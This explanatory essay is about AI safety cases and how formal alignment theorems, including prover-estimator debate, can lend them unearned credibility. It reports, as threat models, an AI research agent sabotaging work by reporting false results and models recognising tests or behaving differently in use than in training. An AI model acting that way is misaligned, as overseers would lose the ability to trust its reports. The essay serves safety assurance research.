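# When formal alignment results give safety cases more credibility than they have earned

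## What is a safety case, and how can a true theorem mislead in one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, cars, medical devices, oil and gas installations and military equipment, often because a regulator will not let the system operate without one. The practice began in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the nuclear industry in 1965, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes it as a response to disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A safety case guarantees little by itself. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 dismissed that aircraft's safety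 case as a paperwork exercise.

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, began to adopt the method around 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the demand that developers be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety Cases*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that the method can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. Feakins and colleagues observe that the founding papers rely on the record of the older industries, and complain that AI researchers adopted the name but not much of the practice, such as starting the case during design rather than at release. Companies have still moved towards the method. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that no frontier reinforcement learning run (training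 by reward) should continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

Developers turn to theorems in safety cases when other kinds of evidence are no longer enough. For a weak model, a developer can use tests to argue that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing. For a stronger one, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it. If the model might get past the safeguards, the developer has to argue that it would not try, and tests are poor evidence for that. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* as the first sketch of a safety case for frontier AI whose central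 evidence is theory about training rather than test results.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case has one claim at the top. In Hawkins's example, that claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. He places a claim beneath it for each hazard in the pump's hazard log: blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. Each of these needs either more claims beneath it or evidence, such as a measurement or an experiment. An argument is the rule that connects a claim to the claims or evidence beneath it; *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as the bridge between what people know or assume and the claim under investigation. For the pump, the argument is that dealing with every identified hazard makes the pump adequately safe, which holds only if the hazard log is complete.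 Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call such a condition a side-claim and want developers to write it down and either defend it or explicitly mark it as an assumption.

A defeater is a possible fact that, if true, would undermine a claim or the evidence for it. Hawkins distinguishes a rebuttal, which is a reason to think the claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which attacks the support for the claim but leaves open whether it is true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked AI safety case. One entry is a clear example of undercutting, in which two claims rest on the same proxy evaluation rather than independent ones. An open entry in the table means that the case needs more evidence or argument at that point, not that it will fail.

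Engineers usually draw all this as a tree. The commonest scheme is Goal Structuring Notation, in which claims appear as goals and arguments as strategies; another takes its name from its three elements, claims, arguments and evidence. Take an invented example. A company wants to sell a hospital an AI assistant that answers pharmacists' questions about medicines. A small part of its safety case, in words, might look like this:

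- Top claim: the assistant is acceptably safe for answering pharmacists' questions at this hospital.
  - Argument: the assistant can do serious harm only through wrong answers or through leaks of patient records.
    - Claim 1: wrong answers are rare.
      - Evidence: a theorem, with the test results that go with it.
      - Defeater: pharmacists may ask different questions from those in the test.
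    - Claim 2: pharmacists catch most wrong answers before a patient takes the drug.
      - Evidence: a trial on one ward.
    - Claim 3: the assistant does not reveal patient records.
      - Evidence: a security audit.

### What a theorem contributes

A theorem has assumptions, which are the conditions it needs to hold, and a model, which represents the real system mathematically. Its proof shows that a conclusion about the model follows from the assumptions.

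Let D be the assistant's training distribution, the population of questions the company samples from to train it. In the model, the assistant errs with a fixed probability p on a random question from D. The assumptions are that the company finishes the assistant before picking 300 test questions independently at random from D, that the answer key is right, and that the assistant behaves in the test as it does in use. Under these assumptions, an assistant with p above 1% has a less than 5% chance of getting all 300 questions right. This is because it gets any one question right with a probability below 0.99, so its chance of getting all 300 right is below 0.99³⁰⁰, which is about 0.049.

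The assistant then gets all 300 right. The company reports that the assistant errs on at most 1% of questions from its training distribution, and the safety case cites the result as "proved 99% honest". Alignment theorems mostly concern training methods and have much longer proofs, but they have the same parts.

Academic convention covers some of these parts. The author checklist in *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, includes an item on whether each theoretical result comes with its full set of assumptions and a complete and correct proof. The authors fill in the checklist themselves. A truthful yes means that the theorem is mathematically sound, but the item does not cover whether any deployed system meets the assumptions.

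In the hospital's safety case, the theorem is evidence only for claim 1. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this in general. They say engineers should carry out proofs outside the safety case, as they would a calculation, and use the result as evidence for a modest claim, such as that a piece of code satisfies a specification. Even then, other evidence is needed alongside the result. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives an example that uses model checking, an automatic check of whether a model of a system satisfies a formal specification. The model-checking step splits one goal into three. The verification result supports one of them, and expert opinion has to support the other two. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020) built a tool for putting machine-checked proofs into assurance cases (the broader term, which also covers properties such as security).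 In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, they still hold that nobody can fully formalise such a case, because formal methods depend on models that people validate by informal means. Similarly, the bound on mistakes is one of four main claims in the debate sketch.

### Six ways to lose the support

The system may not meet one of the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the company took its answer key from an out-of-date drug handbook that is wrong on 3% of the questions in D, and the assistant learned from the same handbook. It can match the key 300 times out of 300 while giving pharmacists the wrong answer to 3% of the questions in D. The theorem is still true because it only says what follows if its assumptions hold. In the logician's terms that Bloomfield and Rushby use, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the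 premises are also true. A proof can establish only validity. Current models may also violate the assumption that the assistant behaves in the test as it does in use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem's conclusion may be weaker than the claim. The theorem limits wrong answers to questions from D, while "proved 99% honest" is a claim about honesty on any question. An assistant can be wrong without deceiving anyone, and it can mislead with a correct answer. The 1% is also an average over D. If questions about children's doses make up 0.5% of D, an assistant that gets all of them wrong and everything else right is within the bound, and it would pass the 300-question test about 22% of the time.

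Bloomfield and Rushby address this problem with a rule that evidence should first support a claim about "something measured" and then a claim about "something useful", with a separate justification for the step between them. They illustrate it with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to put armour on its planes and gave them counts of bullet holes, which showed far denser damage on the fuselage than on the engines. The counts were accurate, but they came only from planes that had returned. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour on the engines. For software, Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who says that the most anyone can prove is that a program satisfies its formal specification, and that whether the specification does anything useful is "not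 susceptible to mathematical argument".

A bound can also be true and relevant but too loose to matter. If pharmacists ask 10,000 questions a day, a ceiling of 1% allows 100 wrong answers daily, and if they catch nine in ten, ten still get through. The same ceiling would be fine for a tool that suggests crossword answers. In commercial aviation, Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure at about one in a billion flight hours. An assistant that answered one question an hour and erred 1% of the time would fail ten million times as often. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most wrong answers kill nobody, but it illustrates how little "99%" means unless we know what error rate the use can tolerate. It is also hard for a developer to reach a tighter bound by testing. In the company's theorem, 300 clean answers give a ceiling of 1%, and a ceiling of one in a million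 would take about three million. For aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years, which is partly why engineers wanted proofs in the first place.

Sometimes the proof is wrong. Suppose the company trained twenty versions of the assistant, ran them all on the same 300 questions and kept one that got everything right. Its researchers state the theorem for the version they kept, but their proof wrongly treats that version as though they had chosen it before the test. If all twenty versions err slightly more than 1% of the time, and do so independently, the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is about 63%, not 5%. The theorem can be corrected, but it then needs about 600 questions instead of 300. A reader who checked only that 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049 would not find the error, and a reader of the safety case would not see the proof.

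A safety case can also go out of date. The company's result concerns the assistant as it was on the day of the test. A month later the company retrains it to give shorter answers, and the hospital opens it to nurses on the wards. Nobody updates the safety case, which still describes the old assistant and its original users. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, describe this problem in conventional engineering, where a design can change during development and no longer match its assurance case. Their remedy is software that generates the case from the design. Feakins and colleagues describe the safety case as a document that engineers keep up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Asking 300 new questions after each update takes little work, but a theorem about a training method is harder to renew, because a change to the method may break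 an assumption the whole proof depends on.

Conditions also drop out as people retell a result, even when each writer only shortens a sentence. The company's technical paper gives the theorem in full. Its abstract shortens this to "errs on at most 1% of in-distribution questions", which omits the 5% risk that a worse assistant would pass the test. In the body of the safety case, this becomes "proved error rate of 1%", which omits the distribution. In the summary for the hospital's board, it becomes "proved 99% honest", which drops the word "error" as well.

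Feakins and colleagues report a case of an idea spreading in this way, though it was a recommendation and not a theorem. An influential paper on AI safety cases briefly suggested that reviewers should also look at "risk cases", a technique that its inventors had meant as a replacement for safety cases. The International AI Safety Report then cited the suggestion, although authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence had already examined risk cases and rejected them. A single missing word can also make a result seem stronger than it is. A footnote in the debate sketch states that the argument "does guarantee robustness to distribution shifts", meaning good behaviour on inputs unlike those in training. The same footnote then describes such guarantees as something that stronger methods might one day provide, so a "not" is almost certainly missing.

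### Neither fraud nor ordinary error

The hospital's safety case can mislead without fraud, which needs someone who knows that a claim is false, and without an ordinary error, which leaves a false sentence that a careful checker can find and correct. The theorem is true. The engineer who wrote "at most 1% of questions from its training distribution" left out a 5% risk that a statistically trained reader would have supplied. The manager who wrote "proved 99% honest" could defend each word, because there is a proof, the figure is 99%, and people do call a source honest when its answers are right. The board relied on a document that qualified people had prepared. The problem arose in the steps between these sentences, which nobody had to write down. The faulty proof is the exception, since it is an ordinary error at its source, but those who cite it still do so in good faith, and the effect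 on the safety case is the same.

The fault is in the support, so finding it does not show that the assistant is unsafe. When a premise turns out to be false, Bloomfield and Rushby mark the claim above it as unsupported, not as false, because a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails. Inferring otherwise is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The hospital's assistant may in fact err once in ten thousand questions. A critic who discovers the outdated handbook has shown that the board lacks a reason it thought it had. The critic would need separate evidence to claim that the theorem was worthless or that the assistant is dangerous.

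### When credibility is earned

One way to tell whether a theorem has earned its credibility is to compare how much two decision-makers would rely on it. One has read the whole theorem and knows how well each assumption holds for the system now in use, while the other has read only the summary. The summary gives it unearned credibility to the extent that the second decision-maker would rely on the theorem more than the first.

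Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter standard, which they take from epistemology and call indefeasible confidence. People must have looked for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision, though lesser doubts may remain. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this is very demanding. They wrote mainly for conventional systems such as flight control, whose developers they expect to have a near-complete understanding of how the system works. No developer of frontier models can currently claim such an understanding, so the credibility of a theorem about one of these models will probably be a matter of degree, with some of its assumptions well supported and others openly in doubt.

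For the pharmacy assistant, the company would sample its test questions from the hospital's own logs, with a separate sample for children's doses. Two pharmacists would check the answer key against current guidance. A statistician from outside the company would read the proof, and the company would repeat the test after every update. The company could then state in the safety case that version 4 correctly answered all 300 questions drawn at random from the hospital's March logs. An assistant with an error rate above 1% would do that less than one time in twenty. This is good evidence for claim 1, as long as the hospital keeps using version 4 and its pharmacists keep asking the kind of questions they asked in March. Whether an error rate of up to 1% is low enough still depends on claim 2 and on how many of the remaining errors the pharmacists catch.

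## How much confidence can a theorem add to a safety claim?

A theorem can bound the probability of harm on the condition that its assumptions hold, but a decision-maker needs the probability of harm overall. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how the two are related. They wrote about physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth, but their formula follows from the axioms of probability and applies to any safety argument:

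P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(argument unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report normally supplies only the first quantity on the right. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A proof that harm is impossible sets the first term to zero but does not remove the second.

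Ord and colleagues sort the ways an argument can be unsound into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. For a theorem, a mistake in the proof is a failure of calculation, and a false assumption is usually a failure of the model.

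The safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, shows how small chances of error add up. It used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk from one hypothetical kind of matter was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. The argument was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that only survivors are around to observe it. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected this. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger risk.

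### A theorem with four assumptions

Suppose the company that sells the pharmacy assistant obtains a much stronger theorem than the one about 300 test questions. Under the new theorem, the chance that the assistant causes a patient's death in its first year is at most one in a million. The theorem has four assumptions: the training questions resemble the hospital's, the answer key is right, the training process converged, and the assistant behaves in use as it did in training. The company's engineers are 90% confident in each. If any is false, they think there is a 5% chance of a death.

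If each of the four assumptions has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. They may well be dependent, since the same careless team could have written the answer key and picked the training questions. If the assumptions always fail together, the chance that all four hold is 90%. If no two ever fail together, the four 10% chances of failure add up to 40%, so the chance that all four hold is 60%. Any other pattern of dependence gives a figure between 60% and 90%.

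If the assumptions are independent, the overall risk is 34% of 5%, or about 1.7%, plus less than one in a million from the case where the theorem applies. However the assumptions depend on each other, the overall risk is between 0.5% and 2%. The hospital's risk is therefore thousands of times the figure in the theorem.

Suppose the company's mathematicians tighten the bound from one in a million to one in a billion. The overall risk falls from 1.71957% to 1.71950%. Further tightening could barely reduce it, because the risk from false assumptions would remain. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case in which a physicist, speaking about a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That is effectively zero, so the more important question is how likely the physics behind it is to be wrong.

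Testing an assumption can change the risk estimate much more than tightening the bound does. If two pharmacists check the answer key and the engineers' confidence in it rises from 90% to 99%, the estimated overall risk falls to about 1.4%, a reduction roughly 5,000 times as large as the one from the tighter bound. The check might also show that the key is wrong, in which case the engineers should return to their estimate of 5%. That estimate is higher, but the hospital would have learned about an error it needed to know about.

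If the engineers would have put the risk at 5% without the theorem, it still cut their estimate by about two thirds. A looser bound of one in ten thousand would have helped almost as much, since it also gives an overall risk of about 1.7%. A looser bound can even be better if it needs fewer assumptions. A theorem that bounded the risk at only one in a thousand, but needed just two assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, would give an overall risk of about 1.0%.

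The example is simplified in that it treats each assumption as either true or false, when a few wrong entries in the answer key might weaken the bound only slightly. It also uses the same 5% whichever assumption fails, although an assistant that behaves differently in use is presumably more dangerous than one trained on slightly untypical questions. Finally, it leaves out the chance that the proof is wrong or that the theorem's definition of harm misses some deaths. If the engineers were 99% confident that the proof is right and 99% confident that the definition covers every death, the chance that everything holds would fall from 66% to 64%.

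When the stated risk is one in a million, doubt about the argument behind it is mainly a reason to raise the estimate, because the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that such doubt could just as well mean the risk is lower than stated. To reduce the effect of a flawed argument, they suggest adding a second one that does not depend on the first. If the hospital had another good reason to expect no deaths, with a 10% chance of being mistaken independently of the theorem, the chance that both arguments fail would be about 3.4%, and the overall risk would be around 0.2%.

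### What a proof and testing support together

The second argument can be a test, and *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine tests with proofs. The paper grew out of a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two shutdown systems, either of which can stop the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was free of faults, so the requirement was that the system fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably believe that it had no design faults.

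Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure through a fault in its design, however long it runs. The probability of perfection is the chance that a given system is perfect. An assessor who sees a valid proof of correctness should raise this probability, but not to 100%, because the specification may be wrong.

Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two backup systems, because a demand that defeats one is often hard for the other as well. Using the probability that the second system is imperfect, instead of its failure rate, avoids this problem. Perfection is a property of the whole system and does not vary from one demand to the next. If the assessor knows the first system's failure rate, learning that the second is imperfect does not change the probability that the first will fail on a given demand. The pair can fail only if the first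 system fails and the second is imperfect, so the chance of failure is at most the first system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect.

A similar multiplication bounds the chance that a single program fails. Suppose a proof makes an assessor 90% confident that a program is perfect, and testing shows that even an imperfect version would fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most 10% of one in a thousand, or one in ten thousand. For the pharmacy assistant, the company can likewise lower the 1.7% figure by reducing either the 34% chance that an assumption is false or the 5% chance of a death if one is.

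Bloomfield and Rushby describe the benefit in terms of how long a system is likely to run without failure. With no other information, a system that has run for some period without failure has only about an even chance of running as long again. If the assessor is already 95% confident that the system has few or no critical faults, the same record means it will probably run ten times as long without a critical failure. Proofs, reviews and good engineering build this prior confidence, which helps to explain how regulators can certify aircraft that nobody could test for long enough.

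The product alone can understate the risk, because both systems may depend on the same mistake, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Judges in an AI debate can share a bias in the same way, and so can AI systems that write and check research. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for such common causes and suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value. In their example, the first system fails on one demand in a thousand and the second has a one in a hundred chance of being imperfect. The product is one in 100,000, and adding the common-cause term doubles the total to about two in 100,000. If both systems were much better, the product could fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. They acknowledge that their suggested value may be too cautious for some uses.

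It is less clear where an assessor should get a probability of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience of assessing one. Later research, such as *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, draws on the operating record of similar earlier systems, but frontier AI has no such long record. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the simple product holds in special cases where one system is simple enough that it may be perfect. If 100,000 lines of code were too many at Sizewell, a large language model is a poor candidate for perfection. A small program that blocks certain actions by the model is a better candidate.

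### Twelve ways to calculate confidence

A full safety case has many more claims than the pharmacy example, and researchers have proposed ways to combine confidence in them into one number. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these proposals for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which link claims by conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which keep disbelief in a claim separate from uncertainty about it. The other used weighted averages.

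Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence that each proposal's results were trustworthy. Most papers offered only an example with a plausible answer. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway then tried to reproduce the published examples and to change them until the answers became absurd. They kept the original weights and rules where possible, so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing the techniques.

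They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve papers. Two of the other three had no worked example they could replicate, and the third had one that was unsuitable for the purpose.

In one counterexample to a technique for scoring safety arguments, a system has 21 hazards. The evidence on 20 of them is reasonably good, but the formal verification for the last has gone badly, and the assessor rates its sufficiency at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The technique still gives the whole argument 0.765, compared with 0.801 when that verification succeeds. If the analyst then describes 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the score falls to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence are the same. In a counterexample to another technique, the assessor has almost no confidence that the hazard analysis is complete. That technique still gives 86% confidence that the system is safe,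 only about four points lower than when the assessor trusts the analysis almost fully.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is no plausible justification for relying on these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system, unless strong and direct evidence shows that the results are trustworthy. They do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. They recognise that a single counterexample cannot show how often a technique goes wrong in practice, but they put the burden of proof on its proponents.

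The calculation for the pharmacy assistant avoids the masking problem. If the engineers were only 5% confident in the answer key, the chance that all four assumptions hold could not exceed 5%, however good the evidence for the other three. But the result still depends on how people divide up the assumptions. An engineer who splits one assumption into two and gives each half the customary 90% lowers confidence in that assumption to about 81% without any new evidence.

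### Residual doubt in Assurance 2.0

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, developers assess the logic of the case before they calculate any probabilities. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), proposes that they also record each defeater and how they dealt with it. An open defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim, and good evidence elsewhere cannot make up for it.

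Developers can close a defeater by refuting it or by changing the system or the argument. They can also accept it as a residual doubt if they have assessed the risk and are confident that it would not change the decision. The 10% doubt about the pharmacy assistant's answer key would hardly qualify, because a 5% chance of a death could easily change the hospital's decision. The company would have to check the key first.

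*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case arguing that a frontier AI system could not give serious help to cyberattackers. It examines in detail the fragment supporting the claim that the developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. That claim rests on three others: that monitoring would detect the attack within a day, that staff would revise the safety case within five more, and that they would shut the system down within another day. The fragment has seven components that need a probability, including the side-claims that connect these claims to each other and to their evidence.

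Assurance 2.0 can combine such probabilities in two ways. The first multiplies them, which gave 66% in the pharmacy example. The second adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gave 60%. Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence, but the second gives a valid lower limit even when the probabilities are dependent. With illustrative values, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main pieces of evidence, the first method gave the fragment a confidence of 0.2 and the second gave zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven components would need a confidence of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expected this to be extremely difficult, and the fragment was only a small part of the full case.

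These figures are low partly because every extra claim reduces confidence with this method, so a more thorough case can look worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the figures by hand to correct for this, which makes the result more subjective. A confidence of 0.2 also does not mean an 80% chance of disaster. In the pharmacy example, a 34% chance that an assumption is false led to a 1.7% chance of a death.

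Barrett and colleagues found residual doubt harder to handle for AI than for conventional systems. Developers using Assurance 2.0 are supposed to assess the risk from each residual doubt, but according to the paper, the framework does not appear to give them a method. In the paper's example, the developer monitors for new attacks because it cannot predict them. If the monitoring is in doubt, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience and adding a new category of residual doubt for conditions outside the developer's control.

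### Do invented probabilities make matters worse?

The 90% and 5% in the pharmacy example are invented, and an engineer in a real company would be guessing too. A critic could say that "1.7%" just replaces one unjustified number, "one in a million", with another. Graydon and Holloway warn that readers may trust a calculation more than a verbal judgement based on equally little evidence. Barrett and colleagues report that, of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

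A hospital that leaves the numbers out and treats its risk as one in a million is still guessing. It is acting as if all four assumptions were certain, which is a far less plausible guess than 90%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about risk management in general, where doing nothing is also a choice and experts' rough, contested probabilities are often all that is available.

A fairer test is to see which conclusions change when the guesses do. This table gives the overall risk for the pharmacy assistant, with independent assumptions and the original bound of one in a million:

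| Chance of a death if any assumption is false | 80% confidence in each assumption | 90% confidence in each | 99% confidence in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 30% | 17% | 2.0% |

The critic is right about the 1.7% figure. The risk varies by a factor of more than 7,000 across the table, so no hospital should approve or reject the assistant based on one cell. But even the lowest figure is about forty times the theorem's bound, and tightening the bound to one in a billion would reduce that figure by only about 2%. The bound would start to matter if the engineers were almost certain of every assumption, or if the assistant would be very safe even if one were false, in which case the hospital would hardly need the theorem.

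Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby think the absolute values from their own method mean little, and recommend using them for comparison, for instance to decide where more work would do most good. Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the inputs less arbitrary by having several language models estimate them in a structured procedure, which they say makes the estimates reproducible. Reproducibility is useful, but Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a technique that always reported medium confidence would be reproducible too.

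Another option is to count doubts instead of weighing them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes a notation called Baconian probability, which puts the number of resolved doubts, or "defeaters", beside the total. If the company had tested three of its four assumptions and had no other doubts, it would write 3|4. This needs no invented probabilities, but it treats a trivial doubt and a fatal one alike. The hospital's board would learn more from a plain statement that the theorem lowers the risk, that nearly all the remaining risk comes from its assumptions, and that the company has not yet checked the answer key.

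## What does the debate theorem prove, and what does its safety case leave open?

The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, does what would take people one to two weeks, and produces something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Rewarding good papers in training would not reliably prevent this, because the agent may understand the work better than the people who grade it. Buhl and colleagues propose training the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge's verdict sets their rewards.

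The sketch's central theorem was still forthcoming when the sketch was written. A team that included Geoffrey Irving, one of the sketch's four authors, published the theorem later in 2025.

### Obfuscated arguments

In a recursive debate, one debater splits its argument into subclaims and the opponent picks the one that looks weakest. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence of who plays better, even though it follows only one line of moves.

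The comparison fails if an argument has a flaw that neither debater can find. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, and researchers call such arguments obfuscated. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two different large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but not which one, so it has a one in ten chance of picking the right interval. If the debaters keep dividing the chosen interval in the same way, for five divisions in all before the judge steps in, the opponent's chance of reaching the flaw is one in 100,000.

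Everyday arguments can have the same structure. A thousand-line program written as one tangled function almost certainly has a bug, but a reviewer, and even the programmer who wrote it, may be unable to say where it is.

### How prover-estimator debate works

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It becomes an estimator, which only has to say how probable each subclaim is. The other debater is the prover. A debate goes as follows:

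1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability and pays the prover a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. The protocol draws "true" or "false" for each one with that probability, and the estimator can take the earlier draws into account.
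4. The protocol works out whether the main claim would hold if the draws were correct, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. If the prover bet in the right direction, it gains the difference and the estimator loses the same amount. If it bet in the wrong direction, it pays.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses by the same rule.

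The stakes rise every round by a factor of 1/r. The main theorem sets r, the reward ratio, to ε/8, where ε is the size of error that the argument has to tolerate. If ε is 0.1, each round is worth 80 times as much as the one before. This prevents the estimator from gaining by lying early and telling the truth later. When it switches to the truth, its new probabilities contradict its old ones, and an honest prover wins more from the contradiction than it lost in all the earlier rounds.

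In the prime number example, the estimator can say that each of the ten intervals has a 90% chance of being free of factors. Suppose the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the interval has no factor, and the prover gains 0.1 of that round's stakes. One time in ten it has a factor, and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is zero, and betting the other way also averages zero. The prover could profit on average only if it knew which interval contained the factor, which it doesn't in an obfuscated argument.

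### What the theorem proves

The main result, Theorem 6.1, proves soundness and completeness. Soundness means, roughly, that the prover does not benefit from lying, and completeness means that it benefits from honesty. Here n is the length of the question in bits, V is the prover's total reward, and η is a small allowance for error. Questions come from a fixed probability distribution.

- Soundness: for every prover strategy, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average reward to E[V] ≤ p/n + η, where p is the fraction of questions that the prover answers correctly.
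- Completeness: suppose the questions have arguments that are provable and stable, with exceptions of at most a fraction γ for each condition. Then there is a prover strategy that earns E[V] ≥ (1 − ε)/n on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever the estimator does.

An honest prover can therefore count on nearly 1/n, while a good estimator can limit a prover that is right 70% of the time to about 0.7/n. If neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, the prover must already be right almost always. Theorem 6.2 makes this precise for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. In any approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with 5ε instead of 4ε, because it allows twice the approximation error in the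 equilibrium. The difference hardly matters to the theory, but a developer quoting an error rate in a safety case would have to know which figure applied.

The error bound depends on these assumptions:

- Provability: a single strategy available to the prover gives the right answer to the question and to every subclaim that comes up.
- Stability: if the probability of each subclaim changes by less than ε, the probability of the main conclusion changes by less than half of ε.
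- Human judgement: the judge's answers in the last round are right. The theorem defines a correct answer in terms of human judgement, so it cannot detect a mistake that people make consistently.
- Equilibrium: training has found strategies that neither side can improve by much.
- Access: the estimator can make many calls to the prover's own strategy, so the prover has no knowledge that the estimator lacks.

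Stability is a demanding condition. Suppose an argument has ten steps that all have to be right. If the probability of each step falls from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 90%. The conclusion moves almost ten times as far as any single step, but stability allows it to move only half as far as a single step. An ordinary mathematical proof doesn't meet this condition. An argument from three independent pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough, meets it easily, because the same change lowers the conclusion's probability by only 0.03 percentage points. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledges that most real arguments will have at least one unstable point, such as first working out what the question means. The theorem treats those points as known to everyone, which the list calls unrealistic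 for debates in ordinary language.

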